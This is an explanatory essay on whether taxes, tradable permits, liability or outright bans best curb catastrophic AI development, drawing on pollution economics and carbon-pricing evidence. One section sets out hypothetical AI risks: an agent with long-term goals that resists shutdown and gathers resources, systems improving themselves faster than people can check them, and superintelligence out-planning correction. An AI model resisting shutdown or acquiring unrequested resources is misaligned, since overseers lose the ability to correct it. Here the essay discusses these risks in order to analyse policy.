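# Incentives versus bans as ways to avoid catastrophic AI development

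## What are soft steering and hard bans, and which AI development paths are at issue?

A government can try to reduce a harmful activity by making it expensive or by forbidding it. Environmental regulators have done both for decades, with carbon taxes, markets in pollution permits and bans on some chemicals, and in 2026 governments faced the same choice over artificial intelligence. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit AI that surpasses human ability but is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). That month more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked their prime minister to back a similar ban, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK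 lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Others would rather change what AI companies find profitable. In July over 200 economists and technology figures signed a letter asking for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*). *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines how a government might tax the industry, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in permits, though more for efficiency, access and sustainability than for safety.

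Soft steering uses taxes, permits, liability or subsidies to influence what developers choose, while the activity stays legal. A hard ban makes an activity illegal, however much someone would pay to continue it. Both respond to externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and aren't included in the price. For example, when a factory sells steel to a builder, smoke from the factory may damage someone else's house, and neither the factory nor the builder pays for the damage.

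### The instruments, with two factories

Macmillan's *Comparing Environmental Policies with an Example*, a page from an economics textbook, describes two plants that each emit 600 units of pollution without regulation. Plant A can clean up cheaply because it is newer than Plant B, which can't. The government wants to halve total emissions to 600 units.

If a rule requires each plant to cut 300 units, the last unit removed costs plant A $150 and plant B $300. If A removed one more unit and B one fewer, the air would be just as clean and the two plants together would save about $150. They could keep making such swaps, saving a little less each time, until the last unit cost them $200 each. Plant A would then emit 200 units and plant B 400.

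A tax of $200 a unit produces this result. Each plant removes every unit that it can remove for less than $200 and pays the tax on the rest. Cap-and-trade, a fixed total of permits that firms may buy and sell among themselves, produces it too. Say the government issues 300 permits to each plant. B would pay up to $300 for one more, and A would part with one for anything over $150, so they trade until the price settles at $200 and A has sold 100. (The textbook has 200 permits changing hands, but that can't be right if each plant starts with 300.)

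If the cost of each further cut rises in a straight line, as the textbook's numbers do, the totals come out like this:

| Rule | Plant A emits | Plant B emits | Total emissions | Clean-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | $0 |
| Equal cuts | 300 | 300 | 600 | $67,500 |
| $200 tax, or 600 tradable permits | 200 | 400 | 600 | $60,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | $270,000 |

The table leaves out the tax payments ($120,000 in all) because they only move money from the plants to the government, though they are still a cost to the plants. The saving on clean-up is 11 percent, but it can be much larger where firms differ more. *Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Goulder and Parry, 2008) cites 14 simulation studies, and in 12 of them taxes or permits would cost 40 to 95 percent less than technology mandates, fixed standards or equal cuts.

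So far the target of 600 units has been arbitrary. One way to choose a target is to set a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. If each unit of smoke does $200 of damage to the neighbours, the right tax is $200 and the right amount of pollution is 600 units, since any further clean-up would cost more than the damage it prevented.

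Under liability, the neighbours sue after the harm is done, and a court makes the plant pay for the damage. Under strict liability the plant pays however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. A plant that expects to pay $200 in damages for every unit has the same incentive as one that faces a $200 tax per unit. But the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns in *Regulatory and Non-Regulatory Approaches to Environmental Policy* (2024) that payments may fall short, because victims can't always prove the full damage and firms can't always pay for it.

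A subsidy of $200 for each unit of pollution a plant removes gives it the same marginal incentive as the tax, but also makes the polluting business more profitable, which can attract new polluters. A phase-out reaches a ban through a schedule of falling limits, such as 600 permits now, 300 in five years and none in ten. That would give plant B time to replace its old equipment.

The EPA calls these approaches an "overlapping continuum", and the two plants show why. A cap of zero permits is a ban, and a high enough tax has the same effect. With the costs above, plant A stops polluting altogether at $300 a unit and plant B at $600. Conversely, if the only penalty for breaking a ban is a fine of $100 a unit, both plants will treat it as a $100 tax and go on polluting. A fixed limit that can't be traded falls in between, because it bans only pollution above a certain level. When both plants have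 to stop completely, pricing loses its cost advantage, because there is nothing left to trade and every instrument costs the same $270,000. Goulder and Parry make the general point more cautiously, saying that the advantage may decline sharply as cuts approach 100 percent.

Still, a tax that stops an activity differs from a law against it. Under a tax, each plant decides how much to emit, and a plant with a strong enough reason to pollute can pay to do so. Under a cap, the government sets the total and the plants divide it among themselves. A ban leaves the plants no choice. The EPA considers bans potentially useful where the best level of pollution is at or near zero.

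Another difference is that a tax fixes the price of polluting in advance but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. If cleaning up turns out to be twice as expensive as the regulator expected, the $200 tax leaves 900 units of pollution instead of 600. A cap of 600 still holds, but the price of a permit doubles to $400. An extra 300 units of smoke might be tolerable for a year or two while the government corrects the tax, but that kind of error is much more worrying when the harm can't be undone.

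A ban makes the activity an offence, whereas a firm that pays a tax on it has broken no law. Faivre and Cen report the standard complaint that firms may treat the tax as a fee and carry on for as long as paying is profitable, though they also count this as a strength, since forbidding the activity may be too strong a response. A prison sentence is hard to treat as a fee, and by Cappelletti's account, violations of the Sanders and Casar bill could bring up to 20 years.

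### Which AI development paths are at issue

A development path is the direction in which people build a technology, including the kinds of systems they pursue and how they train them. The same engineers can use the same chips to build a program that predicts the shapes of proteins or one that runs a company by itself. A path is catastrophic, as the term is used here, if it carries a serious chance of vast and irreversible harm. Faivre and Cen give two forms of such harm: loss of control, in which AI systems turn on humanity, and severe misuse, such as using AI to develop biological weapons. Most of the argument for a ban on superintelligence concerns loss of control, and at least three paths might lead to it.

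On one of these paths, AI automates its own improvement. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI systems did most of this work, and each generation designed a better successor faster than the last, their abilities could grow more quickly than people could test them. People would lose the time they normally have to notice and fix problems, and a flaw missed in one generation might carry over into the next.

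Highly autonomous agents with long-term goals raise a somewhat different worry. An agent is a system that acts over many steps instead of answering a single question. Suppose a company tells one to maximise profits over ten years. The agent can't do that if somebody switches it off in the second year, and it could do it better with more money and computers. So it has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, although nobody asked it to do either. The same is true of almost any other long-term goal. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) lists the ways a goal can go wrong: people may not know quite what they want, they may convey it badly, or the system may carry it out in a way they never intended. In the paper's example, a developer who wants an unbiased program for screening résumés leaves race out of the data, and the program picks up on names, addresses and schools instead.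 An employer can withdraw that program, but it may be harder to withdraw an agent that has a reason to prevent it.

The remaining path leads to general systems beyond human control. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, though laws and treaty drafts define it differently. Such a system could cause a catastrophe even without malice if its aims differed from people's and it could out-plan their attempts to correct it. A developer could follow all these paths at once, since automated research might be the quickest way to superintelligence and the systems doing the research would be autonomous agents.

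This is also why the debate is about development and not only about use. The harm from a data centre's electricity demand grows with use, so a government can charge for use. Faivre and Cen argue that when harm is hard to reverse, it becomes important to act upstream, close to the activity that creates the danger. Their example of an irreversible case is the unrestricted availability of powerful models without safeguards.

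Experts disagree widely about how likely catastrophe is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, point to three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about AI's threats to humanity, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such concerns as overblown. People inside the companies disagree too. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, in a statement that Cappelletti quotes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that the risks are real but thinks the only way to address them is to release products and learn. Faivre and Cen call the probabilities "inherently speculative", and add that developers benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful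 than others, which can feed public fear. The disagreement matters for policy because a one percent chance of catastrophe would justify very costly precautions, while a one-in-a-billion chance probably wouldn't.

### Why developers may take more risk than society would accept

Catastrophic risk is an externality, like the smoke, because the developer keeps the profit from a more powerful system while the danger falls on everyone. As an illustration, suppose a project would bring its developer $100 billion in profit and everyone else $400 billion in benefits, with a one percent chance of a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $1 trillion, twice the total benefit, so society should turn the project down. But the developer has limited liability, so it can lose no more than its assets. If those are worth $500 billion, its expected loss is $5 billion against a profit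 of $100 billion, and it goes ahead with the project.

Better engineering would narrow this gap but not close it. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it also takes account of everyone else it affects. They imagine a social network whose recommendation system maximises engagement, as its owner wanted, but also polarises politics, and whose owner learns of this and changes nothing. Companies have a selfish reason to want systems they can control, so they are likely to spend something on safety even if no law requires it. There is much less reason to expect them to spend as much as the rest of the world would like.

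*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, argues that competition could keep the AI race going even if everyone in it saw the danger and would happily give up some wealth to reduce it. AI executives would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but rivals will overtake a firm that slows down, and a firm will replace an employee who quits. Each of them can therefore conclude that they would lose a lot by holding back and leave the risk about the same. This argument is convincing for employees but less so for the head of a leading company, who, as a reader of the essay objected, controls the firm's resources and could move some of them away from making AI more capable.

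Developers may also expect less harm from their product than society does, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their model. They didn't measure this, but it's plausible. People who are sure that a technology will kill everyone mostly don't start companies to build it, and when firms differ in their estimates of the danger, the firm with the lowest estimate will tend to move first.

The usual ways of dealing with externalities are also weaker for AI. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* compares AI with simpler cases, starting with a bakery. Neighbours can bargain with a noisy bakery, and a city government can deal with its smoke. Pollution that spreads around the world requires countries to cooperate, and politicians have little reason to act on damage that will arrive after they leave office. AI risk has both problems, and people also disagree about whether the damage will happen at all.

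Markets may nevertheless produce too little AI of other kinds, because benefits spill over just as harms do. Pigou wrote about useful knowledge that spreads to people who never paid for it. Similarly, a company that finds a new drug with AI will capture only part of what the drug is worth to patients. So even if the worries about catastrophe are correct, a tax or ban that applied equally to all AI development could do more harm than good. The case for either is strongest where it can target only the dangerous paths.

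## When does economic theory favour a tax, a cap or a ban?

With the two factories, a $200 tax and a cap of 600 tradable permits gave the same result, because the regulator knew exactly what cleaning up would cost. Crépey, Drapeau and Tadese (2025), in *Comparison of Tax and Cap-and-Trade Carbon Pricing Schemes*, find the same match in a model where every company buys its permits directly at the regulator's auction. (The match breaks down when companies have to buy through banks and brokers, which keep part of the money.)

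Real regulators know much less than this, and a firm usually knows its own costs better than the government does. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which instrument does less damage when the regulator gets the costs wrong. Most later work on the question, including work that disagrees with him, starts from his answer.

### Weitzman's result

Weitzman measures clean air rather than smoke, so more is better. Producing q units of clean air has benefits B(q) and costs C(q). Each further unit is worth less than the one before and costs more, so the best amount is the one at which the last unit is worth exactly what it costs. The regulator has to set a tax or a cap in advance and keep it for a while, whereas the firm learns its true costs as it goes and can adjust to them.

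Suppose the regulator sets a cleanup target at which it expects the last unit cleaned up to cost $10 and bring $10 of benefit. It can set a cap that makes the firm meet the target, or tax each remaining unit of pollution at $10. The true cost of cleaning up each unit then turns out to be $2 higher or $2 lower than expected, with equal chances. Under the cap, the firm still meets the target, and the last unit costs it $12 or $8. Under the tax, it cleans up until the last unit costs $10, so it does less than the target when costs are high and more when they are low.

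Neither outcome is ideal. The cap takes no notice of the surprise, while the tax lets the firm respond to its own costs without regard to how the harm changes. Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of the tax over the cap:

Advantage of the tax = σ² × (B'' + C'') / (2 × C''²)

- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, meaning the average of the squared errors. With errors of $2 either way, it is 4.
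- C'' is the amount by which the cost of the next unit rises with each unit the firm cleans up.
- B'' is the amount by which the value of the next unit changes. It is negative, because each further unit of clean air is worth less. A large negative number means that each extra unit of pollution does much more harm than the one before.

If C'' is 2, a $2 surprise in marginal cost changes the firm's cleanup by one unit. When costs are high, the firm skips a unit whose marginal cost runs from $12 down to $10, which saves $11. If B'' is −1, that unit of clean air was worth between $10 and $11, or $10.50 on average, so skipping it leaves society 50 cents better off. If B'' is −6, it was worth between $10 and $16, or $13 on average, so society loses $2. When costs are low, the firm cleans up one extra unit for $9. That unit is worth $9.50 if B'' is −1 and $7 if B'' is −6, so society again gains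 50 cents or loses $2. The formula gives the same results: 4 × (−1 + 2) / 8 is 0.5, and 4 × (−6 + 2) / 8 is −2.

A tax is better when the cost of cleaning up rises faster than the harm, and a cap is better when the reverse is true. A bigger error makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which policy is better. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. The government could set a price for planes and let airlines decide how many to supply. This would bring in the cheapest planes, but there might be too few of them. It is better to order the planes, even though this wastes some money.

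Wrongly choosing a tax can do much more harm than wrongly choosing a cap. With C'' at 2, the tax can never beat the cap by more than $1, while the cap's advantage has no upper limit. The tax also does badly when marginal costs are flat. If B'' is −1 and C'' falls from 2 to 0.5, the tax goes from 50 cents better than the cap to $4 worse, because a $2 surprise now moves the firm by four units. Weitzman concludes that planners who are unsure of both curves will often prefer quantities, to avoid "very bad planning mistakes".

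### What the regulator has to know

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, because if the regulator underestimates the harm, the tax and the cap will both be too lax, by the same amount on average. So not knowing how bad the harm could be isn't by itself a reason to prefer a cap.

A tax can lose its advantage when harm and cost rise and fall together. Suppose that whenever cleaning up costs $2 more than expected, clean air is also worth 50 cents more, and whenever it costs $2 less, clean air is worth 50 cents less. That is enough to wipe out the tax's 50-cent advantage, because under a tax the firm cleans up less when costs are high, which is now also when clean air is worth more. Harm and cost are probably mostly unrelated for ordinary pollution, but they may well be linked for a dangerous technology, since the abilities that make a system profitable, and so costly to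 give up, can also make it dangerous.

A tax compares better with a cap when there are many firms with unrelated costs, because their cost surprises partly cancel out and a single price shifts the work to the firms that can do it cheaply. In the example where B'' is −6, the cap beats the tax by $2 with one firm. With three independent firms and everything else equal, the two tie, and with ten the tax is 70 cents better. But this comparison assumes a fixed quota for each firm. Weitzman notes that if the firms can trade their quotas, they behave like one big firm and the original formula applies again. So this is mainly an argument for letting firms trade, and it is weak where there are only a few firms with similar technology.

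*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends the model and finds that fixed quotas can work better than tradable ones when the regulated things aren't close substitutes. For example, two factories might sit on separate lakes that can each absorb 100 units of waste. If a trade lets one factory release 150 units and the other 50, the total stays the same but one lake is ruined.

A tax also requires somebody to measure the activity continuously, which may be impossible. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine, where nobody can easily record how much pollution seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the right equipment is installed. The government could tax something easier to measure, but then it loses part of the incentive. As Goulder and Parry point out, a petrol tax gives drivers a reason to drive less but not to burn petrol more cleanly.

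### Taxes that rise with the harm

Weitzman's comparison assumes a tax that charges the same for every unit of pollution. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, question that assumption. If each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last, the government can charge more for it, much as income tax rates rise with income. In the example where B'' is −6, the charge would be $10 at the target and would rise by $6 with each further unit of pollution. When costs turn out high, the firm then cleans up only a quarter of a unit less than the target, because at that point its marginal cost and the tax are both $11.50.

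| Policy | Gain over a cap if B'' = −1 | Gain over a cap if B'' = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | $0 | $0 |
| Flat $10 tax | $0.50 | −$2.00 |
| Tax that rises with the harm | $0.67 | $0.25 |

The rising tax does best in both columns. Kaplow and Shavell observe that a cap acts like a tax of zero up to the limit and infinity beyond it, which is unlikely to match the harm. The rising tax also requires less information. To choose the best cap or flat tax, the regulator needs to know how harm rises and what the firms' costs might be, but to set the rising tax it needs to know only the harm. If the harm is uncertain too, the regulator should charge the expected harm, which is the average of the possible harms weighted by their probabilities. Because this average already includes any small risk of a very large harm, Kaplow and Shavell reject the common idea that a cap protects better against such a risk.

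The mathematics is right, and Weitzman had already accepted part of the point in his 1974 paper. He granted that there is no reason in principle to exclude a whole schedule of prices, but left it out because complicated instructions are expensive to draw up and hard to understand. This isn't a strong defence for a single factory, since income tax also uses a schedule of rates and plenty of people manage to pay it. Some other assumptions are a bigger problem for the rising tax.

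Setting the tax requires a usable estimate of expected harm. In the earlier illustration of an AI project, a one percent chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe gave an expected harm of $1 trillion. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected harm would be $10 billion. A developer who stood to make $100 billion would willingly pay the smaller tax but could never pay the larger one, so whether the tax stops the project depends on the estimated probability. A government needs much the same estimate to decide whether to ban the project, so this difficulty doesn't really favour a ban.

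For a tax to work, the firm also has to be able to pay it before the harm occurs. If the government demands $1 trillion in advance from a developer worth $500 billion, the project stops, as it would under a ban. If the government collects the tax afterwards, the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so the other half of the bill doesn't deter it.

Kaplow and Shavell also assume that harm is unrelated to the cost of reducing pollution. They say this usually seems appropriate because a pollutant's effect on the human body has little to do with the price of a filter. Where the two are related, they say, a suitably adjusted tax would still beat a cap. Even if so, the regulator would have to know how harm varies with firms' costs, and the tax would lose much of the advantage of requiring less information.

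Taxing many firms is difficult in practice because the harm from one firm's smoke depends on how much smoke the others produce. One solution is to charge each firm a rate that rises with its own pollution. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) points out that firms then pay different amounts for their last unit of pollution, which makes the same total clean-up more expensive. Kaplow and Shavell would instead announce a flat tax, see how much pollution results, and adjust the tax in the next period. This is a good way to tax smoke, but it only works if a few mistakes are tolerable.

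### Permits with a price ceiling and a price floor

A hybrid gets most of the same benefit without a complicated tax. *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (2009) traces the idea to the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence, who in 1976 proposed combining permits with a tax. Firms trade a fixed number of permits, but if the permit price reaches a ceiling, they can pollute beyond their permits by paying that price to the government. A subsidy for firms that pollute less than their permits allow sets a minimum permit price.

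If the ceiling and the floor are equal, the hybrid is a tax. If the ceiling is too high ever to be reached and the floor is zero, it is a cap. The regulator can always choose one of these settings, so in theory the best hybrid is at least as good as either. The textbook chapter *Regulation with Information Asymmetry* explains that the hybrid can be perfect when costs can take only two values. In the example where B'' is −6, a ceiling of $11.50 and a floor of $8.50 produce the same choices as the rising tax. To find those numbers, the regulator needs to know how the harm changes on either side of the target and roughly how wrong it might be about costs.

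A ceiling on permit prices makes sense in a carbon market, where an unusually cold winter can push up the price and a few extra tonnes of carbon do little damage. But a ceiling also means that the regulator must allow more of the activity whenever firms are willing to pay the ceiling price. Where one unit too many would be a disaster, the regulator should leave the ceiling out. A price floor doesn't have this drawback, because it only rewards firms for doing less.

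### Threshold harm

Weitzman's formula is a local approximation. It assumes that the regulator's errors are small, and that marginal cost and marginal benefit are close to straight lines over the range in which the firm might end up. Threshold harm, which is small up to some level of an activity and very large beyond it, doesn't fit this description. Suppose a lake can absorb 100 units of waste, and at 101 all the fish die, at a loss of $1 million. At 90 units, one more unit does no harm, and the formula would favour a tax if applied there. But at 100 units, one more does $1 million of harm, so no single value of B'' describes the harm at both levels.

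If the regulator knows the threshold above which an activity does unacceptable harm, it should set a cap a little below it. It can let firms trade permits under the cap, because every unit below the threshold is equally harmless. *Addressing climate change through price and non-price interventions* (Stiglitz, 2019) considers a carbon budget for a case where there is no climate change below a critical concentration and unacceptable change above it. The right to emit would then have the same scarcity price for everyone, everywhere. A threshold therefore justifies a limit, but it justifies a ban only if it is too low to allow any worthwhile amount of the activity, or if people who start the activity can't be relied on to stop before they reach it.

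Trial and error works badly when harm jumps suddenly at a threshold. Kaplow and Shavell describe a permit market in which the government issues more permits whenever their price is higher than the harm from one more unit. Suppose 100 units of waste do no harm but the 101st kills the fish. If the government knows this, it stops at 100, but if it judges the next unit by the harm from the last one, it issues the 101st permit. The rule doesn't correct the mistake, because once the fish are dead, more waste does no further harm and the government keeps issuing permits. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that step-by-step adjustment can settle on the wrong amount when harm doesn't rise steadily, but they set the problem aside.

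The answer changes again if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 1,000 units. Each unit of waste then adds a one-in-1,000 chance of losing the $1 million fishery, so each does $1,000 of expected harm, whether it is the first or the 900th. Under Weitzman's own reasoning, a flat tax of $1,000 a unit is then better than a cap, so unknown tipping points don't always call for hard limits. This result depends on the regulator having a credible idea of where the threshold might be. The tax also lets firms kill the lake if they gain enough from polluting it, which is reasonable for a fishery but much less so for something that people can't replace.

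### Irreversible loss

In Weitzman's model, a mistake costs money until the regulator revises its instructions. Revising them later can't undo irreversible harm, so waiting before taking the risk can be worth a lot.

Suppose a new product would bring $10 billion of benefits a year for 20 years, but there is a two percent chance that launching it commits the world to a loss of $5 trillion. The benefits come to $200 billion and the expected harm to $100 billion, so launching at once is worth $100 billion on average and passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose also that a year of testing would show for certain whether the product is harmful. A one-year ban gives up $10 billion and leaves a 98 percent chance of getting the other $190 billion safely, which is worth about $186 billion. So a temporary ban can be right even for a product that is probably safe and whose expected benefits exceed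 its expected harm.

A tax might achieve the same delay. A developer that received all the benefits would choose to wait if it owed $100 billion for launching now and expected to owe nothing after a clean test. But it wouldn't wait if a rival might launch first and take the market.

This argument depends on what people would learn from the delay. If everyone is still just as uncertain after a year of testing, the ban has cost $10 billion and achieved nothing. The regulator therefore needs some idea of how quickly the uncertainty will shrink, and a permanent ban needs some other justification.

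### When a ban is the best policy

A ban can never be the best policy in Weitzman's model. The model assumes that some cleanup is worth the cost but that, beyond a certain point, more isn't, so the best amount is always between none and complete cleanup.

Let V(x) be the total gain to users from x units of an activity, and H(x) the expected harm to everyone else. A ban is best if H(x) is greater than V(x) for every x above zero. Normally each unit is worth less than the one before and does at least as much harm, so if the first unit does more harm than good, the rest will too. In the earlier example of two factories, the most valuable unit of pollution was worth $600 to plant B, so a ban would be right if each unit did more than $600 of damage. Looking only at the first unit fails when that unit does nearly all the harm. A single leak from a laboratory may start an epidemic that further leaks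 would hardly make worse, and in that case the regulator has to compare the total benefit with the total harm.

This condition shows when zero is the best amount, but a high enough tax also reduces the amount to zero. If each unit of smoke does $700 of damage and a third plant opens that gains $1,000 from a unit, a $700 tax rightly lets it pollute, while a ban stops it. So a ban needs another justification. The polluter may be unable to pay the tax, or inspectors may be able to detect an activity but not measure how much of it there is. Often the reason is that safe and dangerous uses look alike.

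Suppose 100 people want to buy a chemical. Ninety of them use it harmlessly and gain $10 each. The other ten gain $30 each and do $200 of harm each. If the government does nothing, society loses $800, since the gains are $1,200 and the harm is $2,000. If it taxes everyone at the average harm of $20, the 90 harmless buyers stop buying and the ten dangerous ones pay the tax and continue. The loss rises to $1,700, so the tax is worse than no policy. A tax above $30 stops everyone, as a ban would, and reduces the loss to zero. A licence would preserve the $900 that the harmless buyers gain, but it would do better than a ban only if checking costs less than $9 a person.

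A ban can therefore be right even when most uses are harmless, if telling the dangerous uses from the harmless ones costs too much. The regulator has to know roughly how common and how harmful the dangerous uses are, and what it would cost to identify them. The answer can change if someone invents a cheaper test.

### Planning for the worst case

Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator in a similar position. The regulator knows how much people want a product and the average harm per unit, but not which people do the harm. It can set any schedule of prices, including taxes that rise with quantity, and it judges each policy by the worst pattern of harm consistent with that average.

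The best policy is a ceiling on what each person may use, with no tax below it. In the worst case the heaviest users do all the harm, so only the largest amount that anyone uses matters. Taxing use below the ceiling would reduce people's enjoyment without improving the worst case. When each person either uses the product or doesn't, the regulator's choice is also all or nothing. Kang works this out for a beneficial product such as a vaccine, where the options are a mandate or no intervention. For a harmful product, the same reasoning leads to a ban if the average harm is at least as large as users' average gain. In the chemical example, the average harm is $20 and the average gain is $12, so the regulator should ban the chemical.

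The conclusion reverses if the regulator knows that the people who want the product most tend to do less harm per unit. A flat tax equal to the average harm is then the best policy, and the regulator can set it without knowing demand. So the choice depends on whether the keenest buyers tend to do more or less harm per unit, which regulators may find easier to judge than how steep a harm curve is. Kang quotes figures on alcohol that suggest the more dangerous pattern, in which they do more, is realistic. Eight percent of American drinkers account for 51 percent of all drinks, and the harm rises steeply with how much a person drinks.

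Kang's regulator chooses to judge policies by their worst case, but a regulator who always did so would forbid many useful things. The model also assumes that the regulator knows the average harm, which people dispute when the harm has never happened. If the regulator also knows the most harm that one unit could do, a less strict schedule with two rates can replace the hard limit. For a risk of catastrophe, that maximum harm may be too high to make much difference.

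Kang also cites earlier work by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, who argue that limits on quantity can be cheaper to enforce because violations are easier to detect. This is probably the most practical argument for a ban. If a product is illegal, an inspector who finds it on a shelf has found an offence, whereas under a tax the inspector must still find out how much the shop sold and whether it paid the tax.

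### Liability, safety rules and measures beyond price

Taxes, caps and bans all require the government to judge a risk in advance. Liability requires less foresight, because a court only has to measure harm that has already happened. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, considers this the main advantage of liability over a tax, which can't reflect everything that affects the expected harm. For example, a tax on lorries can depend on their weight, but it can't easily depend on whether the driver is tired.

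Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with rules that require particular precautions. Which works better depends on whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would manage to sue, and how much each system costs to run. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and a $2 million safety measure would cut its probability from five percent to one percent. The measure prevents $4 million of expected harm, so it is worth having. But it would reduce the expected liability of a firm with only $20 million in assets by just $800,000, so that firm won't install it. If victims succeed in suing only four times in ten, even a rich firm would save just $1.6 million, so it won't install the measure either. A safety rule solves both problems, provided the regulator knows the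 measure exists and is worth the money.

Regulators often lack the information they need, which is why a companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. The 2011 article reaches a similar conclusion about taxes, arguing that courts should apply liability in full and that a tax should make up for the injurers who escape suit. Extreme harm rules out most of these options, because no firm could pay for it and there might be nobody left to sue, which leaves the measures that work before the harm occurs.

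Stiglitz objects to relying on any single price, for different reasons. Textbook arguments for a carbon tax assume that the missing price is the only thing wrong with the economy, and that the government can compensate anyone who loses. In practice, poorer people may spend a larger share of their income on energy, people can't insure themselves against changes in policy, and markets have other failures that a carbon price won't fix. In France, protesters against a planned fuel tax complained that President Macron was worried about the end of the world while they were worried about the end of the month. A government could instead regulate strictly in sectors where most customers are rich, and keep the carbon price lower elsewhere. This wastes some resources, but the fairer result may be worth it.

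Doing this well requires more information than a simple tax does, because the regulator needs to know the harm, who buys what and who can bear the cost. The approach is compatible with pricing. The commission on carbon prices that Stiglitz led with the economist Nicholas Stern called a well-designed carbon price indispensable, and recommended other measures alongside it. But Stiglitz takes opposition to carbon taxes seriously, and asks why so few countries have adopted substantial ones if the standard case for them is sound. By 2025, according to Crépey and colleagues, 43 carbon taxes covered about five percent of the world's emissions, while 37 trading systems covered 23 percent.

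## How much have pollution taxes and emissions trading achieved?

Most of the evidence on pollution pricing comes from carbon, which Finland was the first country to tax, in 1990. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) screened 16,748 papers and pooled 483 estimates from the 80 that tried to isolate the effect of a carbon price on emissions. The estimates covered 21 carbon taxes and trading systems. On average, a carbon price left emissions 10.4 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. In the 17 schemes where the effect was statistically significant, the reduction ranged from about 5 to 21 percent.

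These numbers are probably somewhat too high. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large, and significant results are more likely to be published, so published estimates tend to be too large. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only the estimates with enough statistical power, about 30 percent of the total, the average cut fell to 6.8 percent, with a range of 4 to 15 percent.

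### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without a carbon price, so researchers infer it from firms or places that the price doesn't cover. Suppose a scheme covers large factories but not small ones. Over five years, emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 88 at the large factories and from 100 to 95 at the small ones. The small factories faced the same recession and fuel prices, so without the carbon price the large ones would presumably have fallen to 95 tonnes too. Researchers therefore attribute seven tonnes of the 12-tonne fall to the price. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

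Sometimes no existing group is similar enough to use as a comparison. To study Sweden's carbon tax, one economist built a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted average of countries whose combined transport emissions had closely followed Sweden's before the tax. The economist then estimated the tax's effect from the difference between the transport emissions of the real and synthetic Swedens after the tax began.

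Both methods fail if something else, such as a new subsidy, affected only one group. They also fail if the price itself changes the comparison group. When a covered factory moves production to an uncovered one, the method counts the same tonne twice, as a fall in one place and a rise in the other, although total emissions haven't changed. This is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or actors that the rule doesn't reach. *Does carbon pricing reduce emissions?* (Green, 2021) cites a study of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a permit market for power plants in the north-eastern United States. In that study, the programme cut emissions by 8.8 million tonnes a year in the member states, but emissions in the surrounding states rose by 4.5 million, so about half of the apparent reduction had moved there.

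Poor study design is common in this literature. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues judged 46 percent of the studies to have a medium or high risk of bias. Leaving those out barely changed the overall average, which is reassuring, but this check wouldn't reveal an error that nearly all the studies share. For example, few of them measure leakage.

### Why another review found so little

Green reviewed 37 studies and concluded that carbon pricing generally cuts emissions by zero to two percent a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found cuts of 5 to 21 percent, which they describe as substantially larger, but Green's figure is a yearly rate and theirs is the average gap between actual emissions and estimated emissions without carbon pricing over the whole period of a study. If emissions gradually reach 10 percent below that estimate over seven years, the yearly cut is about 1.5 percent.

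British Columbia's carbon tax shows how much of the disagreement comes from this. Green cites estimates that the tax cut emissions by 5 to 15 percent between 2008 and 2015, and converts the highest to a little less than two percent a year. The larger review puts the reduction at 5.4 percent. Rafaty, Dolphin and Pretis found that carbon pricing reduced the growth of emissions by 1 to 2.5 percent, which is close to Green's range.

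Yearly rates can also be misleading. If a tax makes emissions fall by six percent and then stay there, dividing the cut by ten years makes the tax look weak, even though emissions are the full six percent lower every year. The pooled evidence hints at a pattern between a one-time drop and a cut that grows steadily, because studies covering longer periods report larger cuts, by roughly 0.6 percentage points for each extra year. Most of those studies assumed a constant effect, so this is only a hint.

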